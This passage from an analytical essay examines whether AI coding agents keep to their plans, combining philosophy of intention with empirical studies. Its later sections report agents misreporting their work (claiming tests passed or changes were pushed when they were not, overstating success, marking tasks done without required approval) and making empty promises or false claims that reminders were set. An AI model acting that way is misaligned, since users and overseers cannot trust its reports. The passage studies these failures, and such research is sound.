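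A user who has approved a coding agent's plan may arrange their own work around it, which makes a change more disruptive than if the agent were working alone.

### Resolutions

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, the philosopher Richard Holton calls an intention a resolution if part of its function is to defeat inclinations that the person expects to have later. He defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution because of those inclinations. Someone who has resolved to stop smoking and then accepts a cigarette may be weak-willed, but someone who changes restaurants on a whim is merely fickle. Giving up a silly resolution, such as one to go without water for two days just to see how it feels, can be reasonable and therefore not weak-willed.

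The if–then rule, which would tell the coding agent to write its test even if it sees an obvious fix, has the form of a resolution. Under that rule, an obvious fix would not justify skipping the test, but having no way to run tests would. Researchers could have agents write plans with and without such a rule. If the rule works as a resolution, it should make agents less likely to skip the test when the fix is obvious, without making them persist when testing is impossible.

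Holton thinks people keep resolutions mainly by refusing to reconsider them. Reconsidering a resolution suspends it, and a suspended resolution rarely survives temptation. He contrasts this with rehearsal, in which a person recalls the resolution, and perhaps the reasons for it, without reopening the question of whether to keep it. But rehearsal can easily turn into reconsideration. In experiments by the psychologist Walter Mischel, young children could have one cookie immediately or two if they waited. Children who could see the two cookies were far worse at waiting than children who could not. The most successful ones distracted themselves.

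In a later book, Holton describes a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do something and another to protect the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. An agent that wrote "do not revisit this plan" below its plan would face a similar problem, because that line is more text in the same context, and whatever led the agent to disregard the plan might lead it to disregard the line too.

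### Replanning at every step

Bratman and Holton both assume that a settled question should normally stay settled. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, takes a reinforcement learning perspective and disputes two claims behind this assumption, both of which it attributes to Bratman. The first is that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation. The second is that forming an intention makes people switch from thinking about ends to thinking about means.

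In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns how likely each action is to lead to each situation, and how good the results are. It plans by simulating sequences of actions. In a simple version, the value of action a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + max Q(s′, a′)]

where the sum runs over the situations s′ that might follow, r is the immediate reward, and a′ ranges over the actions then available. The value of the first action already includes the best later ones, so the agent chooses means and ends together. Deliberating and planning are the same activity.

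As an invented example, suppose an agent can patch a bug immediately, which is worth 6 points, or write a test first. Writing the test takes effort equivalent to 1 point and gives a 70% chance of a fix worth 10 and a 30% chance of one worth 2, so its value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − 1 = 6.6. The agent starts on the test, then finds that the project's test software is awkward to use, which lowers the chance of the better fix to 60%. The test is now worth 5.8, so an agent that recalculates at every step will switch to patching for a gain of 0.2. Bratman would say that such a small gain probably doesn't justify reconsidering the plan.

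The abstract's view is compatible with constant replanning, though the abstract does not recommend it. If planning is simulation and simulation takes little compute, an agent may as well plan afresh at every step, and departing from an old plan would not be a lapse.

In some experiments, machines succeeded more often when they replanned more often. In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026), a controller pushed a block using a learned model of how the block moves. It completed an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step and 12.9 when it replanned every six steps. *PilotRL* (2025) reports a 14.96% drop in success when a small language model updated its plan every five steps instead of every step.

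However, replanning more often does not always improve results. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) studied an agent that had to coordinate with a partner. In one setting, the agent replanned twice per episode and earned a reward of 1,533 when it interrupted its plan only if something contradicted its beliefs. Under three other rules, it replanned 43, 119 or 169 times and earned between 1,480 and 1,510. Constant replanning probably helps most when predictions quickly become inaccurate, as they do with a sliding block. When predictions stay accurate for longer, an agent can avoid most replanning by waiting for a contradiction, much as Bratman recommends.

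The abstract's evidence also supports a narrower claim than its conclusion. In experiments with two stages of choice, people's first choices reflect what is likely to become available later. This shows that they look ahead before choosing, but not that they remain open to reconsidering afterwards. Reinforcement learning even has a counterpart to commitment, since researchers often group small actions into an "option", such as getting a drink. In the standard version, an agent that starts an option continues until a stopping condition holds. The remaining disagreement is largely about how often to reconsider, which depends on the downsides involved. None of the three machine experiments included the downsides for a person who was relying on the plan.

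### Eight versions of an instructed plan

Liu and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how coding agents depart from plans. They analysed 21,120 trajectories from four models working on real software bugs. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3 is a general-purpose model, and Devstral-small specialises in code. The developer supplied the plan, instructing every agent to navigate the code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch it and validate the patch. The coding agent with the crashing date function wrote almost the same four steps for itself.

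A program assigned each action to a phase of the plan or to something outside it. Running the project's existing tests counted as outside. On a sample of 320 actions, the program and two human annotators agreed almost perfectly. The researchers then calculated three scores, each with a maximum of 1:

- Plan phase compliance (PPC) is the share of planned phases that occur at least once.
- Plan order compliance (POC) is the largest number of planned phases that first occur in the right order relative to one another, divided by the number of planned phases.
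- Plan phase fidelity (PPF) is the number of planned phases divided by that number plus any other kinds of phase that occur.

The overall score is their geometric mean:

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

In one example, an agent navigates, patches and submits its work. It covers two of the plan's four phases, so PPC is 0.5. Those two are in the right order, so POC is also 0.5, and it does nothing outside the plan, so PPF is 1. The overall score is 0.63. In another, an agent covers all four phases but starts reproducing the bug before it has navigated the code. PPC is 1, POC is 0.75 because only three phases are in the right relative order, and PPF is 1, so the overall score is 0.91.

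These scores do not reflect the reasons for a departure. If the coding agent read the module, patched it and ran only the old tests, without mentioning the test it had planned, it would score about 0.58. It would score no better if it said it had found a suitable old test, then re-enabled and used it, because old tests count as outside the plan.

The researchers tried the standard plan and seven variations:

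| Setting | Main results |
|---|---|
| Standard plan | Devstral-small usually followed the order; GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction; DeepSeek-R1 complied least |
| No plan | All four models fixed fewer bugs, DeepSeek-R1 by a wide margin |
| Reproduction left out | All four fixed fewer; GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small still often reproduced the bug |
| Validation left out | GPT-5 mini did much worse; DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse |
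| Existing tests added at the start and end | DeepSeek-V3 did worse; GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small changed little |
| Summary added at the end | Little change, except that DeepSeek-R1 did much worse |
| Patch moved before reproduction | DeepSeek-V3 did about as well; GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small did somewhat worse |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | All four fixed more bugs |

GPT-5 mini's departures look most like reasoned revisions. On easy problems, where the bug report often shows where the fault is, it tended to go straight from reading to patching. On harder problems, it kept closer to the plan. A good habit of reconsidering plans would produce roughly this pattern. But GPT-5 mini also often skipped reproduction when it had no plan at all, so it may just have been following its usual routine. There is also no clear evidence that its departures helped. It complied slightly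 less on the bugs it fixed than on those it didn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance. For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, compliance was significantly higher on the bugs they fixed.

Habit also explains why Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first when the researchers moved patching before reproduction. Its POC on the bugs it fixed was 0.75, exactly what an agent would score if it followed the standard order every time, and it mostly used that order without any plan, too. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents override a poor order in favour of one that works better for them, but nothing in these results suggests that Devstral-small considered the new order and rejected it.

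Some low scores reflect malformed commands rather than a decision by the model. When the plan left out reproduction, DeepSeek-R1 wrote malformed commands in 349 of the main benchmark's 497 tasks, which often ended its runs early. When the plan added a summary, the model wrote them in 413 tasks. These failures are not revisions of the plan, and calling them lapses of commitment would be misleading.

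Agents can also follow a plan too closely. Liu and colleagues found that agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with none. When the plan omitted the step of reproducing the bug, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small sometimes sensibly did it anyway. But they did so less consistently than when they had no plan, which suggests that they followed the plan even where it was faulty.

In other cases, abandoning a step of the standard plan would have been a reasonable revision. After excluding tasks whose outcome varied between identical runs, the researchers found 31 cases in which a model fixed a bug only when it had no plan. With the plan, the models wrote incorrect tests and kept trying to pass them without making progress, when they would have done better to give up on the tests. The researchers caution that the models may have fixed some of these bugs without the plan because they had seen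 them in training.

How models follow a developer's plan is an imperfect guide to how they follow their own. The developer wrote a single plan for all bugs, so an agent has more reason to depart from it than from a plan written for a specific bug. A self-written plan should also conflict less with the model's trained routine, since both come from the same model. But models may treat a developer's instructions as more authoritative than their own notes.

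### What a reminder restores

Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models fix bugs, which counts against the idea that most departures were well judged. If an agent had skipped a step for a good reason, a reminder should have no effect, or do harm by pushing the agent back to that step. A reminder should help if the agent skipped the step because the plan lost influence as program output filled the context.

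The improvement in bug fixing with reminders is weaker evidence that the plan had faded. Only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely with reminders. Its compliance scores were 0.85 on the bugs it fixed and 0.83 on the rest, compared with 0.81 and 0.78 in the setting with an added summary, where its compliance was nearly the same as under the standard plan. The other models fixed more bugs without complying noticeably more. Liu and colleagues think reminders kept agents from doing irrelevant work, such as exploring unrelated directories. Repeating the bug report might have done that just as well.

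A reminder also adds emphasis. An employee who skipped a step for a good reason may do it anyway once the manager has mentioned it three times. So an agent that completes a skipped step after a reminder may not have forgotten it.

To find out, a researcher could copy the context just after the agent skips its test and ask the copy which planned steps remain. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, questioned copies of agents in this way at several points during 37 coding tasks. The copies correctly answered 93.6% of questions about matters such as failures, risks and decisions. The agents had evidently retained this information, but the questions were about what had happened, not which steps remained. A question may also draw a model's attention to something that had stopped influencing its actions.

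User complaints likewise suggest that loss of information is seldom the main problem. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. They attributed 4.30% of the episodes to the agent failing to carry forward earlier context, and 36.49% to it not following an instruction it had clearly received. But the larger category is a catch-all and could include instructions that were still in the context but had less influence on the agent than before. The language model that assigned the causes also matched expert labels only 72% of the time.

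A more informative experiment would give some agents a good reason to skip the test, such as an existing test that would serve, and give others none. After the agents skipped it, the researcher would show some the plan and others the bug report or neutral text of the same length. If only the plan made agents return to the test, and mainly those with no reason to skip it, fading would be the best explanation. Agents that had skipped the test for a reason should keep to their decision and be able to explain it.

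### Sorting departures by their reasons

Researchers could sort departures into announced revisions, silent departures with a visible reason, and silent departures with no visible reason. A reason is visible if the trajectory contains something that would excuse the departure, even if the agent never mentions it. For example, the coding agent might open a file that already contains a suitable test and then go straight to the patch without comment. Cohen and Levesque's conditions for dropping a goal are a good starting point for deciding which reasons excuse a departure.

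An apparent reason for departing from a plan may not have caused the departure. Suppose an agent planned to write a test but didn't after opening a file that contained an old one. A researcher could remove the old test and rerun the agent many times from just before it opened the file. If the agent wrote a test much more often than it did with the old one present, the old test had influenced its choice. Announced revisions need the same check, because an agent that says it is skipping a step as unnecessary might have skipped it anyway.

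Silent departures with no visible reason will include lapses, but also trained habits that usually work well. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare many runs and check whether the agent skips a planned step mostly when skipping it does no harm.

Stability does not guarantee answerability, or the reverse. An agent that silently drops a redundant step has responded sensibly to the facts, but it leaves the user uninformed, like the driver whose guide speeds off without a word. An agent that rewrites its plan after every tool output and announces each change keeps the user informed, but its plans are no more stable than Davidson's interim reports.

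### Departures and reports in real coding sessions

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares what coding agents said they would do, what they did and what they reported. It uses SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions that developers recorded while working on their own projects. In the 2,646 sessions with both a recoverable plan and a log of actions, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their stated steps.

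This figure combines announced and silent departures, and it probably misses many omissions. The researchers reduced all plans and actions to six types, such as reading, writing and executing. If the coding agent planned to write a test and a patch but wrote only the patch, the missing test would not count, because the agent would still have carried out a "writing" action.

How far an agent departed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). Many departures may therefore have been harmless or sensible. But developers can correct only the problems they notice, and a missing test may go unnoticed for months.

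Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether an agent's final report resembles its plan more than its actions. Let R, P and L be the sequences of action types in the report, the plan and the log. Their index is

Rep = [LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)] / |R|

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence that two records share in the same order, allowing gaps. The index is positive when the report fits the plan better than the log. It was positive in 38.7% of sessions and rose strongly as agents departed further from their plans. The researchers conclude that reports drift back towards abandoned plans.

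Part of this pattern follows from how they define the index. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains the plan's entire sequence, so the report shares with the log anything it shares with the plan. The index can therefore be positive only when the agent has departed from the plan. The tendency may still be real, but the correlation exaggerates the evidence for it.

One report read "All tests pass" although the agent had only searched through test files and never run them. According to another, the agent had pushed its changes to a remote server, but the log contained no push command. If the plan included either step, a user would take the report as confirmation that the agent had done it.

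False claims of this general kind are common. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 reports from SWE-chat. It also classified 339 claims from cases in which an agent admitted the error after a user challenged it. Of these, 69.3% overstated success, while only 3.8% misreported which actions the agent had taken. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its work to the wrong branch and reported "Done". Agents seem more likely to exaggerate what they have achieved than to invent a step, though the claims that users challenged may not be typical.

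Even an accurate report can leave out a departure. Xu and colleagues gave another model the same questions they had asked the agents. It scored 92.7% with the agents' full records but 52.0% with only their reports to the user. Human annotators found that information was most often missing because the reports mentioned something without enough detail. A user who asks "Did you skip anything you planned to do?" may therefore learn more than one who only reads the summary.

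Agents did better in other tests. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave coding agents small projects with a tempting shortcut that would make the work look finished. In 12 runs, most of the 14 combinations of model and software never both took the shortcut and reported the job as done. Two did so twice. The tasks were short and had one-line instructions, so the agents had much less chance to lose track of a plan than in a real session of dozens of actions.

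Tang and colleagues come closest to counting broken commitments that agents also misreport. The agent had misreported its work in 22.58% of the episodes in which developers objected. In 27.56% of these misreporting episodes, it had also violated a developer's explicit constraint, so about 6% of all the episodes with objections involved both. In some sessions, agents marked tasks as done without the approval that the developer had required. But constraints are not always steps in a plan, and Tang and colleagues counted only problems that developers raised in the conversation, which excludes silent departures that nobody noticed.

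None of these studies counts how often agents silently depart from a plan that a user has approved, or how often they disclose this in the final summary. The studies are also less independent than they look, since Yang, Tang and Kraishan all use SWE-chat, whose sessions come mostly from a single product, Claude Code. But SWE-chat would be a good place to start counting, because in 1,211 of its sessions agents used a tool that records when they create and update items on a task list. Researchers could check each item marked complete against the log to see whether the agent had done the work or only changed the list.

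## Whether the commitment is the model's own and outlasts the text

Suppose that while the coding agent is reading the module, someone adds a fifth step to its plan, "update the changelog", and the agent later updates the changelog. This passes the shopping-list test because the agent's actions match the list, but the agent never decided to update the changelog. If it would follow any plan that appeared in its context, it is hard to call the other four steps its own either. It is also unclear whether any of the agent's commitment would remain if someone deleted the plan.

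### Plans that someone else wrote

Anscombe's shopper follows his wife's list because she asked him to, and follows his own list because he decided what to buy. If he finds "butter" on the list in a stranger's handwriting, he has neither reason to buy it. An agent that follows a plan regardless of who wrote it therefore treats the plan as an instruction, even when it wrote the plan itself.

In the transplant experiment, the model had to answer immediately, so it had no chance to object to the foreign reasoning. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave four open reasoning models that chance. Half of the chains of thought were altered, for instance by inserting an irrelevant step, deleting the second half or substituting another model's reasoning on the same problem. Without a warning that the text might have been altered, the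 models were no better than chance at detecting changes. With a warning, they usually did only slightly better, and on two of the three question sets, most results for the deleted second half were not significantly above chance.

The models also spotted changes to another model's reasoning about as well as changes to their own. When told there was a change and asked to locate it, they found an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but almost never found a deleted or reworded step. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were noticing oddities in the text, not recognising their own work. An extra step about the changelog would not look odd in a coding plan, so these models would probably miss it.

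Stronger models are better at noticing text inserted into their responses. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected trivial preferences that each model expressed consistently, such as indie games over blockbusters, then inserted text arguing for the other option. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned inserted reasoning in about 35% of cases, and it never disowned text it had written. With the most helpful form of questioning, it detected 95% of the insertions. It returned to its original preference in 48.6% of cases, but in about half of those it still said the inserted text was its own.

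Models that went back to their own preferences, though, seem to have objected mainly to what the inserted text said, rather than to someone else having written it. Wang and colleagues found that every model resisted inserted text far more when it opposed the model's preference than when it agreed. An agent would have no such objection to a plan that names one of two equally good testing tools, so it would probably use the named tool whoever had chosen it.

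Tests on coding trajectories show that models can rely on superficial signs when judging whether work is their own. Some models, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded than if it had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the trajectories, including most of its own successful ones. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident, and removing the tags changed the results substantially.

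*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which a model checked a word against its own earlier state. Researchers asked Claude models for the first word that came to mind after a sentence, but forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say the word, Claude Opus 4.1 typically called it an accident. When the researchers also inserted a representation of "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for it. Inserting the representation after the reply had no similar effect.

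This is some evidence that a model can distinguish what it was about to say from what someone made it say. But the intention covers only a single word, and the model formed it immediately beforehand. The corresponding test for a plan would be whether the agent disowns the changelog step forty tool calls later.

Developers can also use software outside the model to protect a plan. On some accounts, Anthropic's software now rejects a request if someone has changed the instructions, tools or messages that came before a stored block of reasoning. Developers can have the software drop the block instead, so the model never receives it. This check helps keep the reasoning with the conversation that produced it, but because the software does the checking, it doesn't show whether the changes would matter to the model.

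### The notebook

People also act on plans they can't remember making. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes. They argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up, just as someone with a good memory would have.

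"The Extended Mind" uses Otto's notebook as an example about belief, but the example extends easily to intentions. If Otto writes "dentist, Tuesday at ten" in his notebook, then reads it and goes, it would be strange to say that he is obeying a stranger's order. So an agent's need to reread its plan does not show that the plan belongs to someone else.

Clark and Chalmers emphasize that Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also endorsed each entry when he wrote it, but they are unsure whether a belief requires this, since a person might also acquire a belief through memory tampering. A self-written plan that stays in the context meets all four conditions fairly well, while an inserted step fails only the condition of past endorsement.

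The case also shows that failing to detect a forgery is different from not minding one. Otto would act on a well-forged entry, but he would stop trusting it if he learned that a neighbour had written it. An agent can be tested similarly by telling it truthfully that another program inserted the changelog step, then checking whether it reconsiders if the step is worth doing. It might reasonably keep the step, but giving the news no weight would count against ownership. In the experiment on overconfidence in initial choices, models stuck to an answer more when they believed it was theirs, which suggests that they give authorship some weight when someone points it out.

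*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* attributes an agent's objective to something outside the model if the agent stops pursuing the task when someone removes its harness. Clark and Chalmers could answer that Otto, who relies on a notebook to remember things, would also miss his appointment without it. If that reply works, the intention belongs to the model and its harness together, which is a weaker claim than saying the model itself has it.

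### What software keeps between turns

A model's written reasoning can help it later only if the reasoning stays in the context. Developers have often removed it because it is long and takes up room. It matters most whether the reasoning is kept past the end of a turn, when the agent stops working and waits for the user.

In October 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* stated that its software automatically stripped reasoning from previous turns. Anthropic's current documentation says that the software keeps earlier reasoning by default for some models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, Haiku 5.5 and the Fable 5 models.

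OpenAI's practice varies too. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide that covers GPT-5.5, the text of each step carries over to the next but the reasoning does not. Tool calls are an exception. While the model responds to one, reasoning since the user's last message must stay in place, according to OpenAI guidance that a developer quotes in *Responses API Context Management*. For models that support it, OpenAI also offers a setting that shows the model any available reasoning from all earlier turns. When a conversation grows too long, developers can replace it with a shorter version using an OpenAI function described in *Compact a response*. Whether a plan survives depends on what the shorter version includes.

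Suppose the coding agent writes its four steps in its chain of thought, reads the module, and then asks the user which error message to show. If the software drops the reasoning, the agent can still see the module and its question when it resumes, but not its plan. It may well write a similar plan again, but the old one can no longer bind its actions, including its choice between two equally good testing tools.

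A plan the agent showed the user stays in the conversation, but the private reasoning in which it later changed its mind may not. The agent could then be unable to explain a sensible departure from the plan. This might be one reason reports drift back towards abandoned plans, though Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data can't identify the cause.

### Thinking of a number

If a model could keep a plan without writing it down, losing the text would matter less. The game of twenty questions in the role-play account suggests that it can't, and several groups have since run experiments based on similar games.

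*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* showed two models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text was the same in every game, so it could not record a choice specific to that game. When asked later, the models gave answers spread across all ten options, and their answers changed when the question was repeated in the same game. These changes almost disappeared when the context stated the secret choice.

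Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, used a neat piece of arithmetic. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate trials whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. An honest player who has thought of a number says yes to exactly one of these, so the probabilities of a yes must satisfy

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

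For eleven of the models, the total was below 0.05. These models answered that they had a number, then answered no to nearly every candidate. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.64.

However, a total of 1 would not have shown that a model was remembering a number, since a model that said yes to each candidate 10% of the time would also score 1. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, sampled with very little randomness, said yes to 7 in 89.5% of trials, to 6 in 8.5%, and to the others almost never. It behaved much like someone who had thought of 7, probably because it would pick 7 afresh each time it was asked.

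In a version of twenty questions, the same researchers asked GPT-4o up to 250 yes-or-no questions about the size, weight or hardness of an object it had supposedly chosen. It avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of games. They attribute the contradictions to GPT-4o not having chosen an object, but naming the object at every step and supplying the correct rankings raised the share of consistent games only to 27.5%. So most of the contradictions must have had another cause, such as difficulty handling a long list of comparisons.

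Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested reasoning models more directly. The model hosted a game of Hangman, and after four turns the researchers made several copies of the conversation. They asked one copy to reveal the word and asked the others about words that fitted the clues, including the revealed one. A consistent host would confirm only that word. Across 50 games per model, the four models were consistent in 2–12% of games when the software discarded their reasoning after each turn, and in 82–98% when it kept the reasoning.

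Models could stay consistent without keeping all their earlier reasoning. In one design, the model rewrote a private note each turn, usually shorter than 100 tokens, and was consistent in 76–100% of games. Results varied more when the models played patients with a secret illness. One of the four was consistent only 16% of the time with all its reasoning and 18% with the note, so having a record does not guarantee that a model will use it.

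Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a host with no private record can't succeed. If the clues fit both "jazz" and "fuzz", a model that sees only the clues will respond the same way whichever word is secret, although the correct responses to some guesses depend on the word. The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word. A model that always chose "jazz" after the same opening could play perfectly by working out its choice again every turn, much as GPT-4o did with 7.

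An agent with a strong tendency to write tests will still have it after losing its plan, and to an observer the tendency may look like an intention that survived. The two can be told apart when the options are equally attractive. In Bratman's account, an agent can choose one of two equally good options and then rely on that choice, but an agent that has lost all record of choosing a testing tool can only choose again.

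### How far ahead a model plans without writing

Models may still have unwritten plans. In the rhyme about the carrot, "rabbit" was active in Claude seven words before Claude wrote it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that a model's preference among a fixed set of answers settles before any answer appears in the text, even when the preferred answer is wrong. In Okcu's grid, the model typically settled on a move 523 tokens before stating it.

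Other decisions form much later. In *Hidden Commitment* (2026), a model had to answer from one of two conflicting documents without saying which it had relied on. For a Qwen model, a probe identified the document almost perfectly (AUROC 0.994) while the model was forming its answer. Probes at the end of the prompt and at the start of the response were much weaker.

Models can also keep a concept active internally while writing about something else. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Claude was told to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, and it represented "aquariums" internally as it wrote. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, concepts such as "halfway" and "done" became active, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the response. To be guided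 by a plan, a model must, among other things, keep track of its progress in this way.

Unwritten plans are therefore known to extend from a few words to several hundred tokens ahead, always within a single output. In these examples, the text that prompted the plan was still in the context, including the instruction to think about aquariums and the line about the carrot. An unwritten plan could last longer if the model kept deriving it from the same text, but a new file or error message could change the result, and the model would have no record of its earlier choice to compare it with.

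### Promises that nothing can keep

Some commitments concern a time when the agent won't be running. A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" usually does nothing until the user writes again. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for promises of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or software could carry out. The coding agent's four steps are not empty, because its harness keeps running it until the task is done. A promise like "I'll keep an eye on the build overnight" might be empty, because the agent may not be running then.

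The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, calls from staff, later deliveries and memories for next time. They tested four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters in five set-ups. One had no tools, and another had only basic ones, such as a clock and a calculator. The other three had the basic tools plus either a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass work to human staff. A program then judged each response with the help of a language model.

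With no tools and no information about their set-up, the models failed in 45.9% of responses, making an empty promise in 37.2% and claiming to have already done something, such as setting a reminder, in 8.7%. In another 41.2%, they properly declined or told users how to get what they wanted themselves. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of its responses, mostly because it declined instead.

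These rates are rough. The program flagged some responses that human annotators considered acceptable, and resolving all such errors in the models' favour could lower the 45.9% figure to 31.5%. The researchers also wrote more than half of the requests from templates, including the kinds that drew the most promises. On commands people had given to voice assistants, the failure rate was 26.2%. GPT-6.1 Sol judged its own responses as well as the other models'. The results are only suggestive for reasoning models, because the four smaller models had their reasoning switched off and GPT-6.1 Sol ran at its lowest reasoning setting.

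If a model promises to send a reminder tomorrow but will no longer be running then, the promise is false as a forecast. Whether it also fails as an intention depends on what the model believes. A person can sincerely intend to phone tomorrow without knowing that a storm will cut the line tonight. Bratman objects to intending what one believes to be impossible, so a model that wrongly assumed it would still be running could, in principle, intend to send the reminder.

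In one version of the experiment, the researchers told the models with no tools that they could act only when the user sent a message, and the failure rate fell from 45.9% to 25.0%. Some of the promises may therefore have rested on a mistake about the set-up, and the models stopped making them once it was corrected, as they should if the promises expressed intentions. A model that still promises a reminder after reading that it can't act between messages has either failed to apply that information to its promise or is writing what helpful assistants usually write. In the second case, there was probably no intention.

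A promise that the agent could have kept is more revealing. To send a reminder tomorrow, a model with a scheduler has to call it now, so the test of means applies immediately. The smaller models failed to call the scheduler for 7.6% of the promises that required it, compared with 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. These figures exclude replies that mainly asked for a missing detail, such as the time. Here the forecast is false *because* the agent did not act. Telling the smaller models about their set-up did not make them call the scheduler more reliably.

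Tang and colleagues also had the models rewrite any reply that the program flagged. This lowered the failure rate by 42.5 percentage points when the models had no tools and by 12.5 points when they had a scheduler. Withdrawing the promise is the right correction if the model has no tools. If it has a scheduler, the rewritten reply no longer misleads the user about what the agent did, but the procedure never adds the missing scheduler call, so the user still gets no reminder.
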